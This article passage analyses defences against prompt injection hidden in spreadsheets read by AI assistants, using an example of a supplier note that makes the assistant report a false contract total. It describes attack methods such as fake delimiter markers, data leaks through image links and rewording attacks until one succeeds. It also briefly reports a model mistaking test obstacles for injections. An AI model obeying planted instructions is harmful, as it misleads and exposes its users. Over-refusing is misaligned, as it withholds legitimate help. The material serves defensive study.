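For large numbers of files, a company could start with automatic rules for the rare mechanisms, add a classifier for instructions, and reserve manual checks for files that are flagged or affect large payments. A company that builds its own assistant could also replace the extractor with one that reconstructs what a person would see, as Prism does. Employees who use Copilot or Claude in Excel can't change how the product reads a file, so they have to check the file first and rely on whatever protection the vendor has built in.

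## Can the assistant itself be made to resist?

Vendors can make an assistant much less likely to follow an instruction hidden in a file, and they can limit the damage when it does. The limits work well against theft but do little about a false total like the analyst's $3.8 million.

Microsoft sorts its defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. Probabilistic defences, such as training a model to ignore planted instructions, make an attack less likely to succeed but will sometimes fail. Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack fails, whatever the model does. Removing an assistant's internet access is one example, because no wording in a workbook can restore it.

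### Training models to ignore planted instructions

During training, developers can give a model files with planted instructions and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. People can write only so many of these examples, so OpenAI trained another model to generate them. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how this attacker learns through self-play, earning a reward when an attack works while the models it attacks learn to resist. OpenAI built it partly because the usual robustness tests had become too easy for its latest models.

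Training a model to resist hidden instructions works best on those that no user would want, such as an order to send a file to a stranger. A model trained to distrust every note in a workbook may also ignore legitimate ones, such as "amounts are in thousands".

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 show signs of this problem. The models sometimes mistook an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the October release.

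### How often do planted instructions still work?

Developers publish test results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety. The table shows results for indirect prompt injection. The Claude Opus 5 and 4.8 results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the Opus 4.6 results come from VentureBeat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the GPT-5.6 rates. The GPT-6 rates are 100% minus the scores that 鲍 reports.

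| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agents, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same Gray Swan test | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna (October 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 4.20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 3.77% |
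| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 2.94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |

Models have clearly improved, but the rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies. GPT-6 Luna appears slightly worse than its predecessor, but OpenAI may have made the attacks harder between the two tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) cover newer releases, which may do better.

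None of the rates is specific to office files. TechRepublic lists uploaded files among the ways a planted instruction can reach an agent, but OpenAI's percentages are averages over all its test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but most attacks eventually got through in the graphical interface. A result from a browser therefore does not reliably predict how the same model will behave inside Excel.

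The absence of successful browser attacks against Opus 5 is impressive, but some attacks could still work. If 2% of them did, a test with 129 independent attempts would find none about 7% of the time.

OpenAI used GPT-Red in both the training and the tests, which also limits its results. A model may resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than a note from a supplier who knows how purchasing staff write. OpenAI's models also do far better when the attacker is the person typing. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on following the right instructions when users tried to override them. Buyers comparing products should therefore check which kind of attack a percentage refers to.

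GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% success rate is for a single attack. If that rate applied to workbooks and each attack were independent, ten malicious workbooks would have a 25% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9713¹⁰). A supplier could also subscribe to the same assistant, reword its note in private until one version works, and send only that version. The success rate after many attempts is therefore closer to the real risk than the rate after one. Måløy reproduced his attack on GPT-5.6 less than three weeks before OpenAI published the August results. His success is compatible with a low average rate if an attacker keeps rewording.

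### Marking the file's text as data

An assistant can also tell the model which part of its input came from the file. Microsoft's method, called Spotlighting, does this in one of three ways:

- **Delimiting** puts a random marker before and after the file's text. The developer's instructions tell the model not to obey anything between the markers. The marker has to be random, or an attacker could write a fake end marker and continue with instructions that seem to come from outside the file.
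- **Datamarking** puts a special character between all the words of the file, so that the model has a reminder throughout a long text.
- **Encoding** converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which represents it as a string of letters and digits. The model has to decode it, and can easily distinguish it from the user's request.

Spotlighting reduced the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's models of the time from over 50% to under 2% in the original experiments (Hines et al., 2024). But published defences have often done much worse once attackers adapted to them.

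Microsoft acknowledges that each mode can interfere with the user's task to a different degree. Encoding seems the riskiest for financial tables, because the model could change a digit by mistake while decoding.

Spotlighting would have helped the analyst with the supplier's original note, but not with a false claim such as "surcharges waived for this contract". It is also hard to apply to workbooks that use Microsoft's "workbook rules". Copilot would have to ignore the team's conventions if it marked everything in the file as untrusted, but if it made an exception for the sheet with the rules, anyone who could edit that sheet could give Copilot instructions.

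### Filtering out attacks

Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier that checks outside text for attacks before the model answers. Microsoft trained it on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new ones appear. When the classifier detects an attack, the application has to block the request or take some other defensive step. Blocking the request leaves the analyst without an answer, but she learns that something is wrong with the file. Silently removing the suspicious cell would be more convenient, but it would hide her supplier's attempt to deceive her.

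Prompt Shields looks for attacks, as do the classifiers that companies can run on incoming files, so an ordinary-looking price or exchange rate is likely to pass.

Microsoft has also developed TaskTracker, which looks for attacks in the model's internal activity instead of in the text. It is based on the idea that taking on a new task changes the model's internal state in a measurably different way from reading more data. This is a promising way to detect instructions that sound harmless. But a model that reads a false exchange rate is still working on the user's task, so there is no such change to detect.

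Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a combination of similar measures: classifiers, reminders for Gemini to stick to the user's task, the removal of suspicious links, and requests for confirmation. Gemini can also notify users when it has stopped an attack, but an attack that gets past these defences triggers no notice.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

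Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege: a program should have only the access it needs for its task. To total the supplier's prices, the analyst's assistant needs access to one workbook, but not to her email, the company's other files or the internet. Without that additional access, the assistant can't carry out a planted instruction to steal her email or the other files, or to send data over the internet.

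Companies can set some of these limits themselves. Microsoft 365 Copilot can use any file its user can open, but administrators can put sensitivity labels on files and stop Copilot from summarising those with certain labels. A finance department could use this to keep Copilot away from unchecked files from outside the company. That might have prevented the demonstration in which Copilot found Måløy's document in OneDrive by itself.

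Vendors can also block particular ways of leaking data. After the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injection could send data out in the web address of an image, Microsoft blocked that technique and similar ones, such as the use of certain untrusted links. These blocks are deterministic, so they protect users even when the model has followed the attacker's instruction.

Vendors ask the user to approve certain actions that an assistant sometimes has to take. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, for instance, but the user has to send it. PromptArmor showed that an approval can offer little protection when the request gives no details. Anthropic lists the Excel functions for which Claude asks permission, including those that fetch outside data, load images, run code, or build a cell reference from text. The list does not include SUM, and an analyst who had to approve every sum would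 soon stop reading the requests.

All these limits apply to actions, so they can stop the assistant from sending a stolen forecast to the attacker. But they don't stop it from giving the analyst a false total, because she has already allowed it to tell her the total.

### Tracking where a figure came from

Information flow control is a more systematic way to limit actions. The software labels every piece of data with whether its source is trusted and who is allowed to see it. When it combines pieces of data, the result inherits the strictest labels. Before each action, the software checks the labels against rules. These can forbid sending confidential data to an outsider, for example, or letting untrusted data determine who receives an email. The rules are ordinary code, so text in a file cannot override them. Microsoft's FIDES is an experimental system of this kind.

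In the packaging example, both the $3.8 million and the correct $4.2 million come from the supplier's untrusted workbook. Labels are based on a figure's source, so both would be labeled untrusted, and the assistant could not use the labels to tell which one is correct.

A label could still be useful to a finance team. If Excel showed that a forecast total depended on an unchecked supplier file, the analyst would know where to look first. A company could also block such a figure from the ledger until a person approved it. But labels spread quickly. One supplier's price in a cost forecast makes the total untrusted, then the profit, and soon most of the workbook. Staff would need a way to clear a label after checking the figure, and they might clear labels without checking when a deadline is close.

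### Separating the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which uses two models and combines labels with a strict separation of the user's request from the file. In the packaging example, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The analyst asks for the annual cost of the contract.
2. The planning model receives her request but not the workbook. It writes a short program that collects each product's volume, price and surcharge, and adds up volume × (price + surcharge).
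3. The reading model receives the workbook and extracts the values the program needs. It cannot use any tools.
4. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the source of each value, and checks every action against the security rules.

The supplier's note cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives it. If the note contained an instruction to email the company's forecast to the supplier, the assistant would not send it. This guarantee holds however persuasive the note is.

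But the reading model does receive the note, and might return zero for every surcharge. The software would then add up the numbers correctly and get $3.8 million. The request alone determines the program, so an attacker who changes the data in the file cannot change the program, but can still change the answer it produces. With ShiftMag's hosting offers, the program would convert Krendola's prices as planned, but at the false rate of 0.68.

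Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They do not try to prevent an attack that only makes the assistant summarise an email wrongly, as long as it does not leak private data or change what the assistant does. That exclusion is reasonable for their purposes, but this kind of attack matters most for a financial summary.

CaMeL would still help the analyst because code does the arithmetic and she could look at the extracted values before the program uses them. A column of zeros under "surcharge" is easier to notice than a missing cost in a finished total.

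The separation also reduces the number of tasks the assistant completes. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% with its guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without defences. Unfamiliar workbooks might be harder still. A planning model that has not seen the supplier's table may not account for the surcharges in it, and letting the model read the column headings would expose it to text that the supplier wrote.

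### Can a model guard itself?

Måløy thinks that relying on models to detect attacks is a mistake in principle. A model has to read a text to judge whether it is hostile, and reading it gives the attacker a chance to influence the verdict. He compares this to "asking an interpreter to execute an untrusted program" to find out whether the program is safe. (An interpreter is software that runs code.) If a second model checks the first, the attacker's text can influence that one too. The Next Web quotes him describing the result as "LLMs all the way down".

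*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier on Security, 2026) supports the technical premise that language models have no architectural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Måløy's experience supports the conclusion, since he still got a reworded attack past a stronger model.

The comparison with an interpreter goes too far, because an interpreter runs every valid line it receives, while current models ignore most planted instructions. People also read dishonest letters without obeying them. A model that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" cannot leak a forecast or edit a report, even if an attacker deceives it completely.

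Adding a second model as a classifier can also make attacks less likely to succeed, because the attacker has to deceive both models with the same text. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of attacks and the assistant follows 3%. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.6% of attacks would succeed. But their mistakes are likely to overlap, because a bland, businesslike instruction is hard for both to recognise. If the classifier missed every attack that the assistant would follow, the success rate would stay at 3%.

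Microsoft no longer expects models to catch every attack. In June it wrote that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary", according to The Next Web. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine several layers of defence. Besides those already described, it recommends watching for departures from the assistant's original plan, blocking risky sequences of tool use, and using separate "critic" models to check inputs and outputs.

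Microsoft compares this to how the software industry handles memory errors, a common kind of programming mistake. Programmers never managed to eliminate these errors, so operating systems now make them difficult for attackers to exploit. By this reasoning, a company can use a model that is sometimes deceived, provided that a deceived model cannot do much harm. Microsoft acknowledges that the layers make products slower and more expensive to build, that they sometimes block legitimate work, and that each system needs its own combination.

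Microsoft has the better argument about stolen data, because a blocked connection stays blocked even if the model is misled. Måløy's objection carries more weight in his own demonstration. Copilot had permission to write figures in the quarterly report, so limits on its actions did not prevent it from writing halved ones. The remaining defences are training, marked text, classifiers and critic models, and almost all of them depend on a model that reads the attacker's text.

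Neither side's argument rules out a check that uses no model. Copilot could use ordinary code for the tie-out, to highlight any number in a draft that differs from its source cell. This would catch the halved figures even if Copilot had followed the hidden instructions, as long as the code selected the source cells independently of the model.

### What vendors tell their users

Vendors' public advice differs considerably. Anthropic's help page has the clearest warning, to use Claude for Excel only with trusted spreadsheets and not with vendor files or data imports. The wording was the same in March 2026, when the add-in was still in beta, and after the beta label had gone in June.

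Microsoft's information card for Copilot does not list planted instructions among the product's limitations. OpenAI recommends its spreadsheet add-in for understanding an unfamiliar workbook, which is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's advice. OpenAI and Google both rely on approval steps, which don't help an analyst who only wants a total.

Claude for Excel and its competitors face the same problem, and Anthropic's models have done well in the published tests, so the stricter warning does not mean that Claude is less safe. A company that chose its assistant by the mildest warning could easily end up with a weaker product.

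Anthropic's advice is hard to follow in a finance department, where price lists, bank statements and freight data arrive from outside every day. Its ban on "collaborative documents" could cover any budget that several departments fill in. The same help page also suggests pulling line items from an invoice PDF into a template and mapping imported CSV data to a standard format. Both uses seem to conflict with its warning about vendor files and data imports.

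The advice makes more sense if "trusted" describes a file that someone has checked, not one from a familiar sender. A long-standing supplier has a motive to make its bid look cheap, and a colleague can unknowingly pass on a payload, as in Måløy's demonstration. But the customer then has to do most of the work. Måløy advises Copilot users to treat outside documents as untrusted, review each one before using it, and check the result carefully before sharing it, which The Next Web says is not far from doing the work yourself.

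As a compromise for routine files, staff could open a supplier's workbook on its own, with web search and connections to other services switched off and no confidential files within reach. A planted instruction could then expose little data, and the remaining danger would be a wrong answer, which the analyst can check against the price table. Pasting the supplier's sheet into her own forecast first would remove this protection, because the hidden text would then be beside the company's figures.

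The company should also decide in advance what record to keep. Enterprise customers can send a full record of Claude for Excel's activity to their own monitoring system. Anthropic says that on other plans, the chat history stays in the user's browser and disappears when she clears her browser data. Claude can log its actions on a separate sheet of the workbook, but anyone who can edit the workbook could change that log. If the packaging invoices exceeded the forecast months later, the analyst might no longer be able to show what the assistant had told her.
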